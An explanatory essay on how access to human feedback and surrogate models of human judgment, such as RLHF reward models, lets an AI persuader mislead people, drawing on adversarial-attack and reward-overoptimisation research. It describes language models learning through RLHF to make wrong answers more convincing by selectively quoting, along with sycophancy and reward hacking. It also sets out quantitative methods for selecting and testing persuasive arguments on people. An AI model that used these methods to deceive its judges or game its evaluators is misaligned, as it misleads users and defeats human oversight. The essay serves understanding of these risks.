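# How access to human feedback and models of human judgment affect an AI persuader's power to mislead

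## What do white-box and black-box access mean when the target is a person?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make trained models err and how to stop them. Spam filters were among its early targets, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first attacks on simple statistical filters to 2004. Later work turned to neural networks, especially image classifiers. Researchers sort attackers by what they can find out about the target, since that largely determines which attacks they can use. Persuaders, human or machine, can be sorted the same way. Their target is the judgment of a person, here called the judge, whose belief or approval they are trying to win.

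An adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that makes the target err. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). An image network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though it looked the same to a person.

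Random noise of that size would have done almost nothing, because its effects cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used the network's internals to compute whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value a tiny step in that direction. The change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's internal parameters, J its error and ε the size of the step. Each step has little effect, but the effects add up over the image's many pixels.

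An adversarial example has to cause a mistake, but Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the change to the input need not be invisible and the target need not disagree with humans. Either requirement would rule out people as targets. An adversarial argument, then, is one that a persuader or a search process has selected because it makes a judge accept a false conclusion.

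In a task from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a reader receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), a question about it and two possible answers. She also sees which answer a language model chose and its argument for that choice. She has three minutes to decide which answer is correct. If the model chose the wrong answer, its argument might quote a line from the passage but leave out a later sentence that reverses the line's meaning. The model could write many arguments for the same wrong answer, and only some would convince her. How well a persuader can predict which ones depends on its access to her.

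### Five kinds of access

NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the target, black-box when the attacker has little or none, and gray-box for the cases between. Black-box attackers include both those who can try a thousand inputs and observe the result of each, and those who can try only one. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks more finely, by the information each one uses, and their scheme applies fairly well to people. In the table, a query is one trial of an input on the target, along with any response.

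| Access | What the attacker has | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals (white-box) | The target's workings, and so the effect of any change of input | A faithful model of the person |
| Graded scores | A number for each query | A 0–100 rating |
| Decisions only | A yes or no for each query | A vote or a thumbs-up |
| Surrogate only | A substitute for the target to practise on | A model trained on other people's feedback |
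| No information | At most a few sample inputs | A stranger |

An attacker with white-box access can see the target's full internals, so it can compute how the target will respond without testing anything on it. Against the reader, this would mean working out beforehand how her confidence would change if the argument quoted a different line or dropped a hedge. NIST notes that text adds a difficulty, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one word for another. Even with full access to a language model's internals, the attacker therefore has to search among separate candidate wordings.

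An attacker that sees graded scores but not the model's internals can make small changes in many directions, measure how far each one moves the score, and roughly estimate which direction raises it most. If a new quotation raises a reader's confidence in the wrong answer from 25% to 50%, the persuader learns that it helped, even though the reader is still unconvinced. Wen and colleagues recorded confidence as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% and counted anything above 50% as agreement, so a persuader that saw only whether the reader agreed would have missed this improvement. Brendel and colleagues observe that adding randomness to a model badly disrupts this kind of estimate. Human ratings are already noisy, which presumably gives people some of the same protection.

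Brendel and colleagues built an effective attack that uses only the target's decisions, such as a yes or no. Their method starts from an input that already fools the target, however crudely, and takes random steps back towards the original input, keeping a step only if the target is still fooled. A persuader could similarly start with an argument that a reader accepts because of an invented quotation, then remove the most easily checked falsehoods one by one for as long as she keeps accepting it.

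Attacks of this type can take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), though Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, describe a method that needs 500 or fewer. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of 59 attack methods, found that inputs far from the point where the target changes its decision take more queries to attack. The human analogue of such an input would be a reader who remembers the passage well.

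No reader will sit through even 500 versions of one argument. *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), lists cost and the fear of raising suspicion among the limits on querying a machine. People can also learn from being queried. Wen and colleagues showed no reader the same question twice, because seeing it again might have made the reader better at judging it. A persuader who wants many queries must therefore spread them over many people, so the responses come from slightly different targets.

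Richer feedback does not guarantee a stronger attack. Suya and colleagues compared methods that use the target's top confidence score with one that ignores the score and uses only the label, and the label-only method mostly performed better. The table is ordered by how much an attacker could know, but a poor method can fail to use that information.

With **surrogate-only access**, the attacker designs the attack on a substitute for the target, called a surrogate. The attacker may have trained the surrogate on the target's past responses or borrowed it, and usually has full access to its internals. An attack transfers when an input designed against one target also works on another. According to Suya and colleagues, transfer depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target and how well the attack avoids the surrogate's quirks. Transfer is often partial. In one experiment by Goodfellow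 and colleagues, a direct attack on a network that reads handwritten digits produced errors on 89.4% of images, while examples designed on a second network, trained to resist such attacks, produced errors on 40.9% when shown to the first. Elsayed and colleagues used transfer to reach people, designing pictures on image networks and showing them briefly to human viewers. For the reader with three minutes, the equivalent is a persuader who has practised on a model of other readers and gets one attempt at her.

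**No information.** *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) studies an attacker who cannot query the target or see its parameters or training data, and who has only a small number of samples. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that an attacker with about as many samples as the target's own training set could build a good surrogate from them, and would no longer lack useful information about the target.

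The human counterpart is a stranger, but even a stranger knows a great deal about people in general. Suya and colleagues classify an attacker who downloads a ready-made model by the data used to train it, even if the attacker holds no data of its own. By the same rule, a language model trained on large amounts of human writing does not really belong in the bottom row of the table, even when it faces a reader it has never met.

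### From approval data to a reward model

An evaluator model is any model that predicts how people will judge an input, and it can serve as a surrogate for those people. AI companies routinely build such models to help make chatbots agreeable and useful. They train them on approval data, meaning records of which outputs people preferred, rated highly or accepted. A reward model is an evaluator model that developers train on human feedback and then use to score a system's outputs.

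Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, RLHF for short, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions and follow instructions. They then collect preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same prompt and recording which they choose, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

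The middle step turns comparisons into a single scale. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for each prompt–response pair. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person chooses response A over response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds. A one-point lead means people should choose A about 73% of the time, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A comparison records only that someone preferred A, so if A was wrong and nobody noticed, training still rewards whatever made it look right.

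Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. They trained one on the verdicts of earlier readers, who had no time limit when they judged answers accompanied by arguments. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give two models the same prompt and vote for the better response. Neither dataset includes judgments made under a three-minute limit, so both models are surrogates in the strict sense for the reader in the example.

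The simplest way to use such a model is best-of-n selection: generate n candidate arguments and show the reader the one with the highest score. Training goes further because it changes the system that writes the arguments, so habits that earned high scores can then appear in answers that were never scored. As an attack, training is score-based querying of a surrogate. Unlike a person, the reward model doesn't tire or grow suspicious, and the developer can query it as often as computing resources allow. But the system being trained receives only the reward model's score, and the attack must transfer to actual people to mislead them. Wen and colleagues note that this is harder than fooling the reward model alone, because the system must learn habits that work beyond it.

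This can happen without anyone intending deception. When the system's answer is wrong, training that rewards approval rewards arguments that hide the error. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for what developers want, which is why they limit how far training optimises for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, after which the model became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's explanation was that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the update's new signals together had weakened the main one. Developers now combine preference training with other methods, and Lambert describes a newer one that scores answers in domains such as mathematics by checking whether they are correct, so there is no human judge to persuade.

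### What "near white-box" can mean

Nobody has literal white-box access to a human mind. A persuader can't read parameters from a reader's brain and use them to compute how rewording a sentence would change her verdict. Near white-box access to human judgment can only mean that the persuader has full access to a surrogate model of the person, and that the surrogate is faithful enough to predict how she will respond to new arguments.

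"New" is the hardest part of that definition to satisfy. A model that only stored the reader's past verdicts could reproduce all of them, but it would be useless for choosing what to show her next. A search also selects arguments that the surrogate scores unusually highly, and these may be quite unlike the ones it learned from. Accuracy on everyday answers is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

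A surrogate built from other people's feedback is also limited by how far people agree with one another. In a second task, Wen and colleagues gave programmers ten minutes to decide whether a piece of code was correct. They needed only a small pilot study to learn that their subjects mostly wrote a few simple tests, so their surrogate for human judgment approved any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and only 0.49 between people's verdicts and the code's actual correctness. The two-test rule therefore predicted what a programmer would approve almost as well as a second programmer's verdict did, and better than the code's actual correctness did.

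### Persuasiveness and exploitability

Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves a judge's belief or approval, whether or not its conclusion is true. Exploitability is how much more often a judge accepts false claims when someone has optimised the arguments against that judge. An argument can be persuasive without exploiting the judge at all. For example, an argument that raises a reader's confidence from 25% to 75% by sending her to the right paragraph is persuasive, and she is better off for it.

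Suppose she judges 100 answers, half of them false, and accepts 40 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. After the model is trained further, she accepts 70 answers instead of 60. If the extra ten are all true, her rate of accepting false answers is still 40% and the training has helped her. If they are all false, the rate has risen to 60%. Her total approval is the same in both cases, so researchers who count only approvals cannot distinguish them.

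An experimenter can separate them only by knowing the right answers independently of the judge. In the reading task, a panel of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues could therefore report how often the model was right, how often readers approved, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that readers accepted. They calculated that rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it failed could not distort the comparison. They conclude from this measure that training made wrong answers more convincing. The comparison with the untrained model also matters because a reader with three minutes will accept some false answers even when a model defends them clumsily.

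Many questions people argue about have no such answer key. An experiment might find that talking with a chatbot raised support for a higher minimum wage by several percentage points relative to a control group. This change in belief measures the chatbot's persuasiveness, but we can't tell from its size how many participants learned something true and how many fell for a bad argument.

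## How accurate must a model of the judge be before it helps a persuader?

Practising on a surrogate can help a persuader if the surrogate predicts, better than chance, which changes to an argument would move the judge, even if it differs from her in other ways. A persuader can partly make up for a poor surrogate by testing more arguments on it, and a more accurate surrogate can reduce the testing needed. But more testing also turns up more arguments that the surrogate rates too highly, and past some point these can leave the persuader worse off.

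### Gradient alignment

The theory is simplest for images. A model's gradient for an image is an arrow that combines each pixel's effect on the model's error. It points in the direction of pixel change that raises the error fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

Suppose an attacker knows only the surrogate's gradient and changes the image by a step of length ε in that direction. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed that the target's error then rises by about

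ε‖g‖ cos θ

where g is the target's gradient, ‖g‖ its length and θ the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access would follow g itself, so θ would be zero and the rise would be ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that the attacker keeps when working from the surrogate. A surrogate that is 60 degrees off keeps half the effect, and one that is 90 degrees off keeps none. The formula assumes that the error changes at a steady rate along the step, which is most accurate for small changes.

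Even a rather inaccurate surrogate is much better than guessing. In an image of 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the target's gradient, and half the time it points the wrong way. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's is off by 73 degrees but still keeps 30% of the white-box effect.

Demontis and colleagues identified three influences on how well an attack transfers from a surrogate model to its target: how vulnerable the target is, how closely the two models' gradients align, and how complex the surrogate is. They tested these influences on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s and on classifiers that detect malicious Android apps.

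**The target's vulnerability** is ‖g‖ in the formula and does not depend on the choice of surrogate. Models whose training penalised complicated solutions had shorter gradients and resisted attack better than less constrained models of the same type. Some targets were fragile for very specific reasons. One decision tree separated 8s from 9s partly by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack changed its answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A reader who trusts any argument that contains a quotation is fragile in a similar way. A reader who remembers the passage well has a short gradient, so even a perfect model of her would not help a persuader much.

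Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. In the digit experiment, the researchers trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, and sent the target no queries. The better the two gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. An attacker can't check the alignment in advance, because measuring the angle requires the target's gradient.

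**The surrogate's complexity** matters because a flexible model picks up accidents of its training data. Retraining such a surrogate on a fresh sample of similar images moved its weak points, so an attack built on the old ones was likely to miss the target's. Simpler surrogates were more stable, and attacks built on them transferred better on average. They did about as well with only 20% of the surrogate training data. By analogy, a persuader with feedback from only a few hundred readers might do better with a crude model of what readers in general find convincing than with an elaborate model of those few hundred.

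Making a surrogate simpler helps only up to a point, though. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied surrogates trained to resist attacks. Training against weak attacks made models better surrogates than ordinary ones, but training against strong attacks made them worse. They argue that this training makes a model's gradient steadier but less aligned with the target's, and that with strong attacks the loss of alignment outweighs the gain in steadiness. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examined 68 defended image models and found no consistent relationship between how well a surrogate resisted attack and how well attacks on it transferred.

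Zhang and colleagues also found that a surrogate's accuracy on new images was a poor guide to how well its attacks would fool the target. Among surrogates trained on artificially varied images, the most accurate produced the least effective attacks. A surrogate can classify images correctly and still be wrong about which changes would fool the target.

### Choosing among finished arguments

A persuader can't nudge text in this way, but it can use best-of-n selection, whose benefit also depends on how well the surrogate matches the judge.

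Suppose a language model writes many arguments for the same wrong answer. Each would change the reader's confidence by a different amount, and these true effects have a standard deviation of σ. The surrogate gives each argument a score, and ρ is the correlation between scores and true effects. If scores and effects are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and the relationship between them is a straight line, then an argument that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected effect ρσ above average. With n candidates, the top score is on average E(n) standard deviations above the mean, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over an unselected argument is therefore

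ρσE(n)

E(n) is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. The table gives the gain in units of σ.

| Correlation ρ | 2 candidates | 12 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

If σ is 10 percentage points, a persuader with 12 candidate arguments and a surrogate correlation of 0.3 gains about 5 points over a typical argument. Raising the correlation to 0.6 doubles the gain to nearly 10 points. With the weaker surrogate, the persuader would need about 1,000 candidates, roughly eighty times as many, to gain the same amount.

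Accuracy becomes even more valuable as the search grows, because E(n) rises very slowly. A persuader with 100 candidates would need about two million to match the effect of doubling ρ. Those candidates would also have to be genuinely different, and a language model asked for two million defences of one answer would presumably start repeating itself long before it reached that number.

These correlations correspond to quite modest skill. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a surrogate correctly picks the more effective of two random arguments is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 70% for 0.6. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports results for ten language models trained on people's choices between chatbot replies. On a related scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all ten stayed below 0.74 until the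 researchers gave them extra information, such as the length of each reply. Any positive correlation helps, however small, at least while the assumptions hold.

The formula for selection is closely related to the one for images. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) works through a case in which each candidate is a random arrow and its value depends on how far it extends in some true direction. Picking the candidate that extends furthest in an estimated direction yields an expected gain equal to the maximum possible gain times the cosine of the angle θ between the two directions, so ρ is cos θ. The spread σ corresponds to ‖g‖, and E(n) to the step length ε. No surrogate helps much if every available argument would affect the reader about equally, just as none helps much against a target with a tiny gradient.

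### When selecting harder backfires

Choosing the candidate with the top score also selects for the surrogate's mistakes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. If each score is the true effect plus an independent, normally distributed error, then on average only a fraction ρ² of the winner's lead over the mean score is real, where ρ is the correlation between scores and true effects. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 9%. The persuader gets much less than the surrogate predicts, but still gains by adding candidates.

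In practice, adding candidates can eventually make the results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they call overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold judge's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each small model and scored the results with the gold judge. The small model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

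Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero if the language model's answers are distributed as before and grows as the distribution moves away from the original. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, the last step of RLHF.

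The constants α and β depend on the small reward model and on the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so d is about 1.25 for 12 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

For large n, both d and E(n) grow roughly as the square root of ln n, so the αd part of the curve is close to the simple formula for best-of-n, apart from its units. The β part measures how quickly the surrogate's errors come to outweigh that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks where d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If β were a fifth of α, for example, gold scores would peak at about 1,400 candidates and would not fall back to their starting level until about 200 billion. Few persuaders could select from that many candidates.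 Training can move much further from the original model because each update builds on the one before, but the two methods increase KL divergence at very different rates, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both.

Better reward models delayed the damage. Larger ones had smaller values of β, and more training data generally led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

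Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the search reaching answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and the search will then favour answers far longer than anyone wants. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models produce very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

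### Do the curves hold?

The gold judge in these experiments was a model with the same basic design as the small reward models, so strictly speaking the curves describe how well optimisation transfers from a small reward model to a larger one of similar design. Human judges might start to disagree with a reward model sooner, or disagree about different things. Most later tests have also used a model in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, but its judge was GPT-4.

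More recent studies examine when more selection lowers true quality. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on another model's preferences and again saw true quality rise and then fall in some runs. They also describe cases where more selection always helps, always hurts, or hurts before it helps. According to their theorem, quality changes direction at most once as selection increases. But Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that quality can change direction as many times as the underlying relationship between score rank and true quality does, so a single peak is certain only if that relationship has a single peak. Where there is one peak, a persuader could find it by testing a few levels of selection on real people, but not from the surrogate's scores alone.

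Gui and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the surrogate's errors among its highest scores. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, and a surrogate can be accurate on the other 99% but badly wrong there. If the errors are normally distributed, adding candidates keeps helping. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the gain levels off. If they are much more common, the winner eventually becomes no better than a random candidate, and a higher correlation delays this decline but doesn't prevent it.

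Selection can do worse than picking at random if the surrogate's errors are largest for bad candidates, because the highest scores then go mostly to bad candidates it has greatly overrated. In one simulation with such errors, stronger selection eventually reduced quality even though the surrogate's ranking accuracy was 83%.

Real reward models seem to fail like this only occasionally. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidates per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was better than average. The six exceptions were all in writing code, and for three of those reward models, any amount of selection made the results worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had also found no sign of unusually frequent extreme errors in the reward models they measured,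 although they warn that future ones could have them. Gui and colleagues measured correctness rather than human approval, and selecting from 32 candidates is only light optimisation, so their result does not rule out worse results under heavier optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge to study how much approval data a surrogate needs. They prove that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}). Here K is the KL divergence, which grows as the persuader searches harder, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given question. More data therefore helps little when the persuader barely searches, and a persuader with little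 data soon stops benefiting from a harder search.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gold score rose in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, which is encouraging for learning from inconsistent human judges. They leave a test with actual human preferences to future work.

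A surrogate judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a misleading guide to how well it trains a writer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Some reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, those trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher ratings from the gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

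One reasoning judge improved from 60% to 83% agreement with the gold model after training. Stories optimised against the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803 but then fell to 501, while stories optimised against the untrained version stood at 542 at the same point in the process. A persuader would therefore have done better with the more accurate judge if it stopped at the right moment, but slightly worse if it kept going. The gold judge was again a model. It ranked 79% of pairs of human-written stories the same way as Reddit votes, but the researchers had no such check on the stories their models produced.

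### Shared and unshared flaws

For a persuader, the gold score stands for the judge's approval. Overoptimisation curves show what happens when a surrogate's scores diverge from that approval, but they can't show approval diverging from the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and mention people choosing outputs that only appear to be what they wanted.

Optimising harder against a surrogate can give a persuader two kinds of argument. The first kind exploits a flaw that the surrogate shares with the judge. For instance, a program that passes the simplest tests but fails on harder inputs will pass Wen and colleagues' two-test surrogate, and will probably fool many of the programmers it imitated. Searching harder for such programs makes the persuader more effective and the judge wrong more often.

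Other arguments exploit a flaw that only the surrogate has. If a reward model has learned that quotations make an argument convincing, it might give its highest score to an argument that quotes the same line eight times. The three-minute reader would find this strange and might trust the argument less. When gold scores fall while the surrogate's scores keep rising, the search is probably finding flaws like this. Eventually it can select only arguments that exploit them, because a reader's confidence can't go above 100% but there may be no limit to how far a surrogate can overrate an argument.

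*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a similar split in work on images, where a surrogate's gradient combines a part that transfers between models and a part specific to that surrogate, and repeated steps build up both. Attackers often reduce the specific part by averaging over several surrogates, and a persuader could do the same. Under the normal model, averaging six surrogates that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the judge raises the correlation to about 0.61 if their errors are independent. However, reward models tend to make similar mistakes. If every pair of surrogates has a correlation of 0.5, the average of six reaches only 0.39, and adding more surrogates could not raise it above about 0.42.

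A surrogate can share a person's flaws without working like a human mind. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent inputs differently. Any attack that changes the input works equally well on both, but an attack that changes one network's internal representations generally fails on the other. A persuader can only change what a person reads or hears, so a surrogate that predicted her responses to every argument would be as good as a white-box model.

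Such a surrogate would share all of the judge's flaws and add none of its own. Larger reward models, more approval data and averaging all help developers avoid strange outputs that nobody likes. Insofar as they do this by predicting approval better, they also help a search find false arguments that people accept. People's ratings will eventually reveal the strange outputs, which people dislike, but not the convincing false arguments, which they rate highly.

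## How much can a persuader learn by trying arguments on people?

A persuader without a good model of human judgment can try its arguments on people and keep the ones that work. This approach fools many image classifiers, which give exact answers to thousands of queries. A person will answer only a few, and not very consistently, so a persuader learns little from any one judge. It can learn a good deal by pooling answers from many people, and some companies already do this on a large scale.

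### How queries reveal what to change

Suppose a classifier gives an image 80% confidence for "panda" and 15% for "gibbon". The attacker wants to shrink the gap between the two, J, from 0.65 to below zero, where the label changes. Without access to the classifier's internals, the attacker can't compute the gradient of J, but *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes two ways to proceed without it.

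One is to estimate the gradient by experiment. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the image and queries the classifier again. If u is the pattern, μ a small number that scales it and x the original image, the estimate is

g = u · [J(x + μu) − J(x)] / μ

If μ is 0.01 and J falls from 0.65 to 0.64, the fraction equals −1, so moving the image further along u should lower J again. A single estimate is very rough because nearly all of the random pattern is unrelated to the classifier's error. Averaging the estimates from many patterns cancels the irrelevant parts. With k patterns and an image of d pixels, the average has a cosine of about √(k/(k + d + 1)) with the true gradient if the scores are exact. For 784 pixels, 80 patterns give a cosine of about 0.3. A surrogate whose gradient has the same cosine with the true gradient would therefore save the attacker about 80 queries at every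 step.

The alternative is random search, which doesn't use the gradient. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the attacker changes the image slightly, queries the classifier, keeps the change if J has fallen, discards it otherwise, and repeats. One of the strongest attacks of this kind alters square patches of the image and often succeeds within a few dozen queries.

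If the classifier returns only a label, most small changes to the original image don't change the output. An attacker can instead measure how far the image is from a change of label. In *BO-DBA* (Zhang and Yu, 2023), the attacker picks a direction and pushes the image along it until the label changes. It then finds the point where the label changed by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten halvings locate that point to within a thousandth of the starting interval. Because the distance to that point is a number, the attacker can search for directions in which it is shorter, using a statistical model of the distances measured so far to choose what to try next.

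The number of queries an attack needs varies enormously. Dashtbani and colleagues estimate that strong score-based attacks need dozens and decision-based ones need thousands. Zhang and Yu needed fewer than 200 queries to make changes as small as those earlier decision-based methods made with more than 15,000. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of a thousand to a million queries for the attacks known at the time. Among the score-based methods Zheng and colleagues compared, the most efficient used a surrogate model to suggest promising directions, then checked them with queries.

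### Why people are harder to query

A classifier stays the same between queries, so if an attacker changes one patch of an image and the score changes, the patch must be the reason. But a reader who rates an argument 50% on Monday might rate the same argument 75% on Tuesday because she slept better. This noise is especially damaging to binary search, where one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half and wastes every later query.

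The person being persuaded also can't be reset between arguments. If one argument raises her confidence in a claim from 25% to 50%, the next one starts from 50%, and she already knows what the first one said. However many more times the persuader queries her, it can't learn how she would have responded to the second version if she had never seen the first.

At three minutes an argument, 500 queries would also take her 25 hours, and she would grow suspicious long before the end.

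Unlike classifiers, people explain themselves, which makes them easier to query in one respect. A reader who objects that the paragraph after a quotation contradicts it tells the persuader which part of the argument failed and how to repair it, while a classifier's score would show only that something was wrong. A chatbot can collect several such objections in one conversation. It is unclear how much they help, though, and debaters who received feedback in one experiment did not significantly improve.

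### How many people a comparison takes

Since a persuader can't show one person both versions of an argument under the same conditions, it has to show each version to a different group and compare the averages. The number of people needed in each group is about

m = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the difference the persuader wants to detect. The figure 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (5% significance), and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

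Suppose people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points. To detect a 1-point difference between two messages, the persuader needs about 9,800 people per message, or 19,600 in total. The table also shows how many people the persuader needs if the answers are only yes or no and about half are yes, which raises the standard deviation to 50 points.

| Difference to detect | People per message, 0–100 rating | People per message, yes or no |
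|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | 390 |
| 5 points | 390 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 39,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A persuader who improved an argument through 100 steps, each worth a point, would need nearly 2 million people to test every step to this standard. Most persuaders could not recruit that many, but a service with 100 million users could enrol 1% of them each day, enough for about 50 such comparisons.

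The persuader can test arguments on fewer people if it asks for their opinions beforehand. If those answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, adjusting for them cuts the number of people needed from 9,800 to about 3,500. But asking beforehand may put people on guard.

A bigger saving comes from dropping the demand for statistical significance. Scientists need it because they want to avoid false conclusions. A persuader only wants to choose a better argument than it would have chosen otherwise, and a weak test is still better than none. Testing each argument on m people gives a measured effect whose correlation with the true effect is

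ρ = σ / √(σ² + s²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects across arguments. This is the same ρ that measures a surrogate's accuracy, so the expected gain from choosing the best of n arguments is again ρσE(n). A test on people is in effect a surrogate whose accuracy the persuader can buy.

### What campaigns gain from testing

Political campaigns in the United States routinely buy this kind of accuracy. According to Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, the company tested messages for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. In its experiments, online participants watch either a campaign's ad or an unrelated public-service video, then say how likely they are to vote for the candidate.

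Its tests of 617 video ads for Democratic candidates in 2018 and 2020 suggest what σ might be. In 2018, the average ad raised support by 2.3 points immediately afterwards, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In congressional and other lower-level races in 2020, the average was 1.2 points and the standard deviation was 0.5.

If a campaign tests 12 ads on 1,000 people each, the 2020 figures and the assumed standard deviation of 25 points for answers give a correlation of about 0.53. The winner should then beat a typical ad by about 0.44 points, an improvement of about a third. With the 2018 figures, the gain is about 2.2 points, which nearly doubles the effect. Testing more ads on the same 12,000 people is not necessarily better. With 100 ads tested on 120 people each, the gain with the 2020 figures falls to about 0.27 points because the results become too noisy to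 use well.

Combining queries with a surrogate can work better than using either alone. Suppose the campaign first uses a surrogate with a correlation of 0.3 to pick 12 ads from 1,000 drafts, then tests those 12 on 1,000 people each. Under the same assumptions, the expected gain is about 0.8 points, compared with 0.49 from the surrogate alone and 0.44 from testing 12 random drafts. A language model can write the drafts cheaply, so the only large expense is people's time.

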